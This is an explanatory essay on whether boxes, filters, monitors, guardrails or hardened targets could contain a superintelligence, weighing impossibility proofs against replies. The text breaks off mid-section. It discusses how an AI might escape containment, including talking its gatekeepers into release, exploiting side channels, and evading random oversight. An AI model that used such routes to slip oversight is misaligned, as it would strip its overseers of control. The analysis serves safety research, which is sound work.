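# Can any defence guarantee safety against a superintelligence? The impossibility arguments and the replies

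## What does it mean to guarantee safety against a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some experts reserve the word for an AI that outdoes the combined intelligence of humanity, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements. No such system exists yet, but a growing number of companies explicitly aim to build one. Researchers therefore ask whether anything could stop such an AI if it tried to do something its builders did not want.

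Alignment tries to give the AI motives that people would endorse. Another approach uses shields. A shield is any barrier outside the AI's own motives that people put up to stop it from causing harm. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) calls the two approaches motivational control and capability control, and adds that researchers generally regard capability control as a temporary measure at best. Whether they are right has long been disputed.

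A defence can only be judged against a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can know, reach and do. A safe that resists a drill may not stop a burglar who has the combination. For a superintelligence, the threat model has to specify whether the AI can talk to people, whether it can rewrite itself, and how wide the capability gap is (how far its ability exceeds that of whoever or whatever oversees it). These choices strongly affect which defences could work. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens one extreme threat model to medieval knights facing nuclear weapons. Restricting access to horses and swords would not help those knights.

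### Where a shield can stand

The oldest idea is isolation, which means running the AI on machines with few or no connections to anything else. The goal is containment, where the AI can affect the world only through channels its builders have approved. Some channel always stays open, because an AI that nobody can consult is useless. There may also be side channels, which are routes around the barrier that its designers did not model, including the people who operate the AI.

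A shield can also operate on the open channel. A filter is a program that accepts or rejects a model's inputs or outputs without access to the model's internals. A monitor watches what the AI does over time and raises an alarm or halts it. Both depend on telling harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, which becomes more difficult as the behaviour gets harder to understand.

That difficulty is the reason for giving the job to other AIs, which might follow what a human reader could not. The builders then need grounds for trusting those AIs.

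Finally, a shield can stand in the outside world, at the places where an AI would do its damage, such as power grids, payment systems and weapons stores. The Forum commentary points out that hardened targets resist an AI from any source, including one that a criminal has stripped of its safeguards, whereas a box protects people only from the AI inside it. The drawback is that there are many targets to harden. The commentary's list includes nuclear weapons and power plants, water supplies and self-driving cars.

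### From the box to the hardened world

The problem of boxing a program predates most concern about superintelligence. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to prevent a program that handles confidential data from leaking it. He suspected that a guarantee might be unachievable even in moderately complicated systems, according to *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026). The mathematician I. J. Good had by then described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The engineer Eric Drexler later argued that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" because a prisoner who thought a million times faster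 than the jailers would have years of subjective time to find a way out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, then staged a role-play in which he played the boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He often succeeded, though not always. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against being confident that a superintelligence would stay confined forever, and much of the field turned to alignment. Interest in safeguards revived in 2025, when two researchers at the policy institute RAND proposed that reliable ones might be feasible. In 2026 the argument became more technical, as researchers tried to prove particular barriers sound and proved that certain kinds of barrier cannot be.

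### How strong is the claim?

"Safe" can refer to claims of very different strength. Three of them are guarantees, which either rule out a stated harm or set an upper limit on its probability. A claim of risk reduction is weaker because it does neither.

| Claim | What it asserts | Everyday example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute guarantee | The stated harm cannot happen, whatever anyone does | A full ten-litre drum cannot spill eleven litres | One case of the harm |
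| Conditional guarantee | The harm cannot happen while the listed assumptions hold | A bridge carries any lorry up to 40 tonnes, provided the steel meets its grade and has not corroded | One case of the harm while every assumption holds |
| Probability bound | The harm has at most a stated chance, given the assumptions | The sea will overtop a dyke in no more than one year in a thousand, if past storms are a fair guide | Floods well above the stated rate |
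| Risk reduction | The harm is less likely than it would otherwise be | A seat belt lowers the chance of death in a crash | Equal death rates with and without the belt |

Even the drum's guarantee covers only the specified harm, and eight litres of solvent can still start a fire. Schroeder de Witt makes a similar point about AI, that limiting how much information can leak out of a system does not by itself limit the harm the leak can do. Anyone who offers a guarantee against a superintelligence therefore has to specify the harm and show that limiting the controlled quantity also limits that harm.

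Most serious proposals aim at a conditional guarantee. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a software layer between an AI and the world, and proves mathematically that only actions on an approved list can pass through it. Greater capability does not help an AI get past the layer as the proof describes it. The AI can still get through if the running program differs from the one in the proof, or if the specification (the precise statement of which outcomes count as safe) leaves something out. The guarantee also weakens as the list gets broader, and it protects almost nothing if "run any command" is an approved action.

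The comparison with a bridge is slightly misleading because a superintelligence might look for the weakest part of a defence, which traffic on a bridge does not do. It might also work to falsify an assumption that was true when the engineers wrote it down. Probability bounds have the same problem. Engineers can estimate the dyke's failure rate because they have long records of storms and because where storms strike does not depend on where the dyke is weak. There are no records of attacks by superintelligences, and an intelligent attacker would target the weakest part.

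How long a defence must last also matters. If each year is independent of the last, a dyke with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has about a 10 per cent chance of failing within a century. That risk may be acceptable for a flood, but Yampolskiy thinks it is not acceptable for human extinction. He concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for completely safe AI, and that with existential harms "there is no such thing as partial safety". *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, also disclaims perfect defence, but it regards safeguards that delay an attacker and expose the attempt as worth having anyway.

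### What "no shield works" can mean

Claims of impossibility need the same care. Yampolskiy quotes a distinction that Yudkowsky drew between two uses of the word "impossible". One means a mathematical proof from stated axioms. The other means "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy is after the first kind, but a proof establishes only the sentence it proves, and "no shield works" can stand for at least three sentences:

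- No single shield works against every possible AI.
- For each shield, some AI defeats it.
- This particular AI defeats every shield.

If "works" means only "prevents the harm", the top two sentences are logically equivalent. They are not equivalent if "works" also requires the shield to let harmless activity through, as any useful shield must. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) separates these two requirements for a guardrail, a program that decides whether to run each piece of code that an AI submits. A guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks nothing else. The paper proves that no guardrail can be both. The proof holds for any definition of "dangerous" that depends only on a program's behaviour and applies to some programs but not others.

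The theorem proves that no single guardrail sorts every possible program correctly, but not that every guardrail lets some dangerous program through. A guardrail that blocks everything lets no dangerous program through, though it is useless. The designer must choose between missing some dangers and refusing some harmless work, and refusing harmless work may be acceptable.

*Pandora's Toolbox* has a related result about blacklists, guardrails that block only the programs on a finite list. There are infinitely many dangerous programs, so every blacklist misses at least one. But no single program defeats every blacklist, because the designer can add any given program to the next list.

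If an AI defeated every shield, all three sentences would be true. But a theorem about sorting programs or about lists does not prove that such an AI exists.

In practice, the difference is who moves first. Defenders who can choose a shield after learning which AI they face fail only if that AI defeats every shield they could build. Defenders who must choose the shield first are in a worse position, because they fail if any AI they might face defeats that shield. Self-improvement pushes defenders towards the worse position, because the AI may change after they design a shield for it. This is one reason Yampolskiy takes a self-improving superintelligence as his worst case. He also cites a "global" version of the control problem that covers all advanced AIs at once, on the ground that a single escape could be enough. Successfully boxing one AI would not solve that version.

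### The two arguments

The case for impossibility, put together from several authors, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A superintelligence finds strategies that its defenders cannot foresee.
2. The defenders have to block every strategy that leads to catastrophe, while the AI needs only one that succeeds.
3. One failure is irreversible, so the defenders cannot learn from it and try again.
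4. Therefore only a defence about as capable as the AI can suffice.

The conclusion is that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage, a hypothesis the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Option control*.

The premise about foresight has broad support. Amadori and colleagues find that virtually all experts who expect superintelligence soon also expect that it would outmanoeuvre human attempts to control it unless alignment is solved. This is evidence of what those experts believe, which nobody has been able to test.

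*Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs Yampolskiy's position from an interview, gives the most severe version of the demand that defenders block everything. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He also compares it to a perpetual motion machine. The software comparison has some force, since no complex program has ever met that standard, but it assumes that the shield must be as complicated as the AI, and a shield may be much simpler. The perpetual motion comparison is weaker, because known laws of physics forbid such a machine, whereas it is disputed whether any comparable law rules out a shield. He contrasts a failure of safety, which would be irreversible, with an ordinary cybersecurity breach, after which a company can usually repair the damage and carry on.

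Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also requires that a defender can block a strategy only by foreseeing it. The opposing case starts from barriers that block unforeseen strategies, such as a wall without a door, which stops plans its builder never thought of.

1. A superintelligence remains subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics.
2. Some barriers draw their strength from those limits, so greater intelligence gives an attacker little or no help against them.
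3. A catastrophe takes a chain of successes, and defenders can break the chain at any link.
4. Slow or failed attempts cost the attacker resources and raise the chance that someone notices.
5. Therefore a defence weaker than the AI can exclude some harms under stated assumptions and make others less likely.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe their claims about limits, cost and detection as a hypothesis. But the value of detection depends on time, and according to the Forum commentary, the repeated security reviews RAND envisions could take years, which is too long if an AI's abilities jump within weeks.

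Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a fast catastrophe requires more than intelligence. The AI must also have or quickly acquire the necessary knowledge, use it to gain control over something dangerous, and then misuse that control. This chain of requirements is reassuring only if the AI can fail at each one separately, and an AI capable enough to meet one may be capable enough to meet the rest.

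Luuk accepts that shields are futile and only alignment is left if every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw leading to critical authority and a superintelligence will find it. He denies that this premise follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would have to find the flaw, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and whether it could do so depends on how people built the system. He expects the least protection in purely digital settings such as machine-speed financial transfers, where an AI can test its ideas and act on them almost at once, with no physical key or second person required.

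## Must a defence be as capable as the AI it is meant to stop?

The case for impossibility ends with the claim that a defence must be about as capable as the AI it has to stop. In the strongest version, the defence must itself be a superintelligent (SI) agent. Carlsmith named this the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis in 2024.

A guard strong enough to hold the AI would also be strong enough to threaten the people it works for, and the two could join forces. Even if they never cooperated, things could go badly if each stopped following orders for its own reasons. Carlsmith thinks such arguments, together with a general pessimism about boxing, led alignment researchers to pay too little attention to shields.

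According to the hypothesis, the defender must have superhuman ability and must be an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals through its own choices. The arguments for the hypothesis are mostly about ability.

### Strategies that people cannot foresee or recognise

The main argument starts from what Carlsmith, in a revised 2025 essay, calls superhuman strategies. Some are strategies people could not have thought of, so nobody can block them in advance. Others are ones people cannot recognise as dangerous while the AI is carrying them out, so nobody can catch it in the act. A strategy can have both properties.

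| | People can recognise it under way | People cannot recognise it under way |
|---|---|---|
| **People could have thought of it** | Close the route in advance, or catch the AI in the act | Close the route in advance |
| **People could not have thought of it** | Catch the AI in the act | Neither method works with human effort alone |

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, compared people facing such an AI to a chess novice who plays a strong program and cannot imagine everything it might do. The version of the entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, also states that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. This point resembles Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability. The novice can at least recognise a checkmate, but Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a worse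 case, in which someone in the 11th century looks at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Even with the whole plan, that person may not see that the machine will cool a room, because it depends on physics that nobody knew at the time.

We can only judge roughly how many strategies of this kind a superintelligence would have. The companion entry *strong uncontainability* argues that it would have many, partly because people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although the two were biologically the same. Human psychology is a particular worry because it is complicated and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The argument against expecting many is that some domains have well-known rules. Chemists, for example, understand molecules precisely enough to be confident that some results are impossible for any agent, however clever. The case for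 expecting many strategies is therefore stronger for an AI that can talk to its operators than for one that can only affect a few well-understood physical quantities.

### What kind of help would defenders need?

Carlsmith concludes that making an environment robustly secure against a superintelligence will require superhuman work, either to anticipate its strategies or to detect them in progress. But he thinks several weaker, narrower or less agent-like AI systems might do that work together, perhaps with human help.

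This is why he called the full hypothesis "worryingly plausible" in 2024 but did not think it obvious. He listed several ways it could be false. The guard might be a superhuman security program with no goals of its own, or a tool that is not an AI, provided people can verify how it works. Defence might also be easier than attack in some areas. To illustrate the ability required, he used rough numbers, with humans at level 10 and a superintelligence at level 100. He would be fairly optimistic about large numbers of trustworthy overseers at level 99, but pessimistic if the most capable trustworthy ones were only at level 11. This slightly relaxes the matching claim, because it allows defenders to be a little weaker than the AI if they have other advantages.

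The 2025 essay makes an exception for cases with "significant defense-favoring asymmetries". A footnote adds that people might be able to build some environments to be secure from the ground up. The essay discusses both exceptions only briefly, although they bear directly on whether a defender has to be as capable as the attacker.

Equal ability might not be enough either. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one protecting a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The protector may realise that there are countless ways to steal the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late, and that nobody could block them all. The protector's problem is the number of ways to steal the painting, and a locked steel case might help more than a cleverer protector.

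An overseer can also fail by checking too rarely or reacting too slowly. Suppose an AI needs five bad actions to escape and the overseer checks one action in a thousand at random. Carlsmith calculates that the AI has a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping without any of the five being checked. If it needs a thousand bad actions, the overseer has about a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one, but the check doesn't help if the AI escapes before anyone reacts. A more intelligent overseer solves neither problem unless it is also cheaper or faster to run.

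A defender could match or exceed an AI on most tasks and still miss its plan. The Arbital entry allows that an AI could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among strategies that people find hard to explore.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

People who want a formal basis for the matching claim often cite the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. In its popular form, which is looser than Ashby's theorem, the law is that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to control.

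He presents it as a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator), played on a table of outcomes. D chooses a row, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wants to keep the set of outcomes as small as possible, whatever D does.

The theorem assumes only that no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that if R always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, then R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

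The proof is short. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it can appear at most *c* times in the whole table. That means a single outcome can deal with at most *c* of the disturbances, and dealing with all *r* of them takes at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby prefers to take logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

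A simple example is a circular dial with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. A disturbance turns the dial to one of the positions, and the defender can then turn it back by zero, one or two places. This meets Ashby's condition, because two different positions stay different when the defender turns each back by the same amount. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there must be at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. The defender can reach that minimum by always turning the dial back to 0, 3, 6 or 9. If only position 0 is safe, the defender can prevent harm in three of the twelve cases.

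| Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Doubling the responses from 3 to 6 lowers the minimum from 4 to 2, and so does halving the disturbances from 12 to 6. Under the formula, removing disturbances works as well as adding responses, though the popular form of the law leads people to think about adding responses.

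The game lets the defender see each disturbance before responding to it. Ashby also considers a regulator that learns of a disturbance only through its effects, such as a thermostat that cannot react to a cold flask put in a water bath until the water starts to cool. He shows that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it receives about the disturbance. Thermostats are still useful because they can detect a small error in time to prevent a large one. Similarly, a defence against AI that reacts to damage can work only when the damage has a mild early stage. If the first visible effect is the catastrophe, the defenders need some other source of warning.

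### Does the law support the matching claim?

Ashby's law concerns the number of available responses, not intelligence. He gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that need different exposures and distances. The camera must have at least twenty settings, but it does not have to be intelligent. Similarly, a brilliant guard who can turn the dial back by at most two places has no more responses than a dull guard with the same limit.

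Intelligence matters for choosing the right response. A defender who cannot tell two attacks apart will respond to both in the same way, and under Ashby's condition this produces two different outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, at least one of the attacks will succeed. Ashby makes the same point in terms of communication. A regulator's capacity to carry information about the disturbance through to the response limits how well it can regulate. A wide capability gap could severely reduce that capacity. This is the best argument from Ashby's law for the claim that a defence must be as capable as the AI, and it fits Carlsmith's worry about strategies that people cannot recognise.

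But many shields do not meet the condition. One example is a gate that the defender can open or shut. If shutting it really does stop everything, every attack in the "shut" column has the same outcome, so two responses are enough for a million different attacks. It is still difficult to know when to shut the gate, since it cannot stay shut all the time. Stopping can also be dangerous. Carlsmith's example is an AI that is helping to fight a war, where switching it off might let the enemy invade.

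Ashby allowed for tables that break his condition. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*ck*). On the dial, a loose gear that sent pairs of disturbances to the same position would make *k* equal to 2 and cut the minimum from four outcomes to two, without adding any responses. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), the systems theorists Heylighen and Joslyn call this effect buffering and write that the popular form of the law "does not hold in general" because it leaves buffering out. The matching claim depends on the popular form, so it leaves buffering out too.

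Their example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison with only two actions, moving about at random more or less quickly. These two actions are normally enough for it to cope with a complicated environment. But the example is weaker evidence about defences against a superintelligence, which could look for weak points, unlike poison in a pond or traffic on a bridge.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology", warning that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options for effective control. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible. The theorem is true, but it does not establish which table describes a particular AI and its defences. Anyone using it to support the matching claim would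 have to show separately that, under each response the defenders have, different attacks would still lead to different outcomes.

### Walls and guards

Ashby himself described two extreme kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to a negligible disturbance of the tissue inside. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust, so the fencer's defence must be as complex and mobile as the attack. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between the bars of a prison cell and the prison's guards.

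The matching claim is plausible for the fencer and the guards, but much less so for the shell and the bars, because they do not have to identify an attack to stop it. Suppose a peg keeps any disturbance from pushing the dial past position 2. Only three positions remain, so the defender's three responses are enough to return the dial to 0 every time. The peg cuts the number of disturbances to match from twelve to three, and it works the same way whether the disturbance comes from a gust of wind or a superintelligence.

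The difference between adding responses and removing the AI's options matters most when the AI is far more capable than the defender. A defender who relies on adding responses has to keep pace with the AI, and would probably fail against a superintelligence. Removing options may not require keeping pace. The novice in Yudkowsky's chess example cannot foresee the program's moves, but knows that even an unbeatable program will not upset the board, because it has no arm.

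A wall stops only what has to go through it. A tortoise's shell protects it from most bites, but an eagle can pick the tortoise up and drop it on a rock. The entry *rich domain* describes the problem more generally. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can neither search it for all the best strategies nor use its known rules to put firm limits on what can happen. Noughts and crosses on paper is not rich, but according to the companion entry *real is rich*, almost every real-world problem is or might be. Even in a game of chess between two people in a room, a player could bribe the referee or switch the pieces when the opponent is not looking. Neither is a legal move, so a proof about legal moves would not rule them out.

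A more capable AI is therefore still more likely to find a way round a wall. But the wall's builders have to establish that every route to the harm passes through it and that it holds, whereas a guard has to keep outmanoeuvring the AI indefinitely.

Whether the builders need to match the AI depends partly on how they establish that the wall will hold. One method is to have a red team attack it. Carlsmith argues that this gives good evidence only if the red team's abilities are comparable to the AI's, and that even then the evidence is limited. If Bob tries hard to escape from a prison and fails, Fred may still escape, even if he is only about as clever as Bob, because he thinks of something Bob did not. So builders who rely on testing still need a red team about as capable as the AI. They do not need one if their confidence comes from a limit on every possible attacker, such as a law of physics,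 but they must then have described the real wall correctly.

The table applies this test to some common defences.

| Defence | What has to happen when the AI does something new | Does the matching claim apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A person or AI that reviews the AI's actions | The reviewer recognises the danger in time | Yes |
| A team that counters attacks as they occur | The team recognises the attack and finds an answer | Yes |
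| Fixes for known weaknesses | Somebody has already thought of the weakness | Yes |
| A missing network connection | Nothing | No, unless there is another route |
| A list of approved actions | A program compares the action with the list | Not to the comparison, but yes to the choice of list |

Even where a defence seems to need to be as capable as the AI, it may need less, because recognising a bad plan can take less skill than inventing one. Carlsmith counts this as an advantage of oversight over trying to block in advance every route the AI could take.

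The list of approved actions is a mixed case, as are many practical shields. The software layer in *Containment Verification* can reject an unlisted action without understanding why the AI chose it. But whoever writes the list must judge what an AI could achieve by combining the approved actions in ways they have not thought of. They could miss a superhuman strategy, and the software would then allow it while working as designed.

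## Is there a proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in a peer-reviewed journal, proves that no single program can correctly sort all other programs into harmful and harmless ones. Whether people can contain a particular AI is a different question. The paper received a lot of press attention, and many popular accounts misread it as showing that nobody could build a complex AI without unintended consequences.

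### The halting problem

The theorem rests on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts from 1 to 10, while others run forever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether a program will stop, for any program and any input. Turing proved that no such method exists.

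Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write another program, called Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own code. Contrary loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

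Anyone who sees the checker's answer can predict what Contrary will do. Turing's proof rules out only a method that is right about every program.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a way to tell harmful programs from harmless ones. They prove that no method does this for every program:

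1. Take any program P, together with its input.
2. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running P harms nobody, because it is only a computation. The new program is therefore harmful exactly if P halts.
4. A perfect harm checker, applied to the new program, would reveal whether P halts.
5. No method can reveal that for every P, so there is no perfect harm checker.

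The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general version in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of a program's text, such as its length. The theorem about guardrails in *Pandora's Toolbox* is a related result.

So far the argument is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, that it might receive any input from the state of the world, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. With the right input, such a machine could behave like any of the programs in step 2.

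Step 3 limits what the theorem can prove about shields, because it assumes that isolating the computation from the outside world makes P harmless. All the harm comes from the one harmful operation. If the builders removed that operation, every program would be harmless and there would be nothing left to check. The theorem therefore proves that no general method can predict exactly when a system with the power to do harm will use it, but it does not prove that isolation fails.

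Alfonseca and colleagues would answer that an AI without such power is not much use. They concede that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that is at best "arbitrarily small, yet positive". People already run billions of programs on connected machines without a formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war. They write that it is "not obvious" whether that practical confidence could extend to a superintelligence.

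### The reply from Cambridge

Within weeks, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts the theorem but points out that engineers need to know only about the program in front of them, so they do not need a method that works for every program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally proved that far more complicated software, including an operating system, does what its designers specified.

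This does not fully answer Alfonseca and colleagues, who also assume that the machine runs whatever program it finds in its input. Even for one particular machine of this kind, the question of which inputs lead to harm is still undecidable. CSER therefore also disputes the assumption, arguing that builders could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. As Turing noted, people can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing what to work on.

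Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. But a program does not become unpredictable just because its language is powerful, since CSER's one-line program could be written in the same language.

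A machine can run arbitrary programs and still have a provable limit. For example, a machine might run any program it receives but be able to print only digits. No general method can predict whether it will ever print a 7, but anyone who reads the machine's code can prove that it will never print a letter. If harm requires printing a letter, the machine is safe, however unpredictable its computation is.

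The same example applies to a newer paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), which uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Gödel's theorems establish that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. "Irreducible" roughly means that the only way to work out what the AI will do is to run it. The digit printer's behaviour is both undecidable and irreducible, but its limit still holds.

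For a real AI, it is difficult to find a limit that is provable and also rules out the harm. CSER does not claim to have found one, and warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem shows that predicting them is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols before stopping as is possible with their number of internal states. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had identified them only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines were unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024. That it took decades to understand machines with five states is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a superintelligence, but the result also shows that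 a problem with no general solution can have a provable answer in a particular case.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Like the guardrails in *Pandora's Toolbox*, a checker can block every dangerous program if it may also refuse some harmless ones. One way is to approve only the programs it can prove harmless. It would then refuse any program from step 2 unless the checker could prove that P never halts.

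One version, proof-carrying code, requires the AI to attach a formal proof of safety to each action it proposes, and a simple program checks the proof. The drawback, according to Gumbau Mezquita (2026) in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is that safe actions are lost when their proofs are too long. This loss may be large for a very capable AI, whose most useful actions might be the hardest to prove safe.

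Builders could also avoid arbitrary programs from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no method can check every possible AI. They propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that have been proved to meet a requirement, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, each guaranteed to meet the requirement.

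Their example is an ordinary neural network. Each layer performs a fixed amount of calculation, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If the input also has a fixed length of *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2^*L* possible inputs. The problem is therefore decidable, but testing every input is infeasible. A message of 40 characters takes up 320 bits, which allows about 10^96 different inputs, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

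Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it. A "judge" program accepts or rejects the output, and the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. Halting matters because the judge has nothing to check if the network never finishes.

The guarantee holds because no output that the judge rejects can leave the system, but it is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. In their simplest example, the judge checks that a number lies between 0 and 1, which takes one line of code. A judge that rules out harm to people would have to predict the output's effects in the world. If the output is itself a program that someone will run, the judge faces the halting problem again and must refuse some harmless programs.

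They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. This may not hold when doing nothing is dangerous, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI helping to fight a war.

### Does self-modification bring the problem back?

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues in a June 2026 preprint. He accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system. But he argues that a useful guarantee has to hold for every finite configuration, because an AI that rewrites itself may turn into something nobody has checked. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in all finite structures.

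Trakhtenbrot's theorem puts no limit on the size of the structures. An AI on a particular set of computers can only take forms that fit in their memory, and for a fixed memory the question is decidable. The possible configurations would still be far too many to check one by one, so decidability helps only if one proof covers them all.

Gumbau Mezquita then proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that even when people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. In his view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

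This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification always produces a program that answers at most one. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always replies "unsafe" is always right about it. The undecidable question was whether the current version is safe, and the conclusion assumes that this is already known.

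A system can keep changing without losing its guarantee if it stays within a family of programs that all have proofs, like the one Melo and colleagues describe. Gumbau Mezquita notes that restricting the permitted modifications can take a system outside the scope of his theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

He also proves the simpler result that for any set of tests, some program passes them all and misbehaves elsewhere, because the tests cover only a finite number of inputs. A superintelligence that knew or guessed the tests might be such a program. The result applies to checkers that only observe behaviour. A checker that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs with one proof, such as a proof that a program that doubles whole numbers never returns an odd number.

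### Does unpredictability rule out safety?

Another argument for impossibility does not use the halting problem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
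3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The weak step is the one from prediction to intelligence. It holds if the person predicts by skill alone, but there are other ways to predict. A chess novice can name a grandmaster's next move with certainty when there is only one legal move. Someone with a copy of a program can predict its output by running the copy first on the same input.

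The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) marks the proof as not fully rigorous because it depends on an unstated definition of "superhuman". The survey adds that the proof does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough, and raises the question of how much predictability is sufficient.

A chess novice who cannot foresee a master's moves can still confidently predict that the master will win. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about the developers of Deep Blue, who did not know which moves it would make but knew that it would try to win. Such predictions are reassuring only if the expected result is good, and the novice expects to lose.

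But the novice can leave the table whatever move the master makes. Similarly, people can limit what an AI's decisions can bring about. If an AI can only answer yes or no, people can prepare for both answers even if nobody can predict which it will give. Acting on the answer could still be dangerous, and the limit no longer works if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI can never be completely safe also assumes that safety depends on predicting the AI's individual actions. That is reasonable for a defence that has to respond to each action, as a guard does, but not for one that blocks a whole class of actions, as a wall does. Yampolskiy's own literature review cites the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures even after machines surpass humans.

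### How hard is checking in the worst case?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether an AI is safe is possible in principle but takes too long. The paper describes an AI as a policy, a rule that assigns an output to each input, and states that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete.

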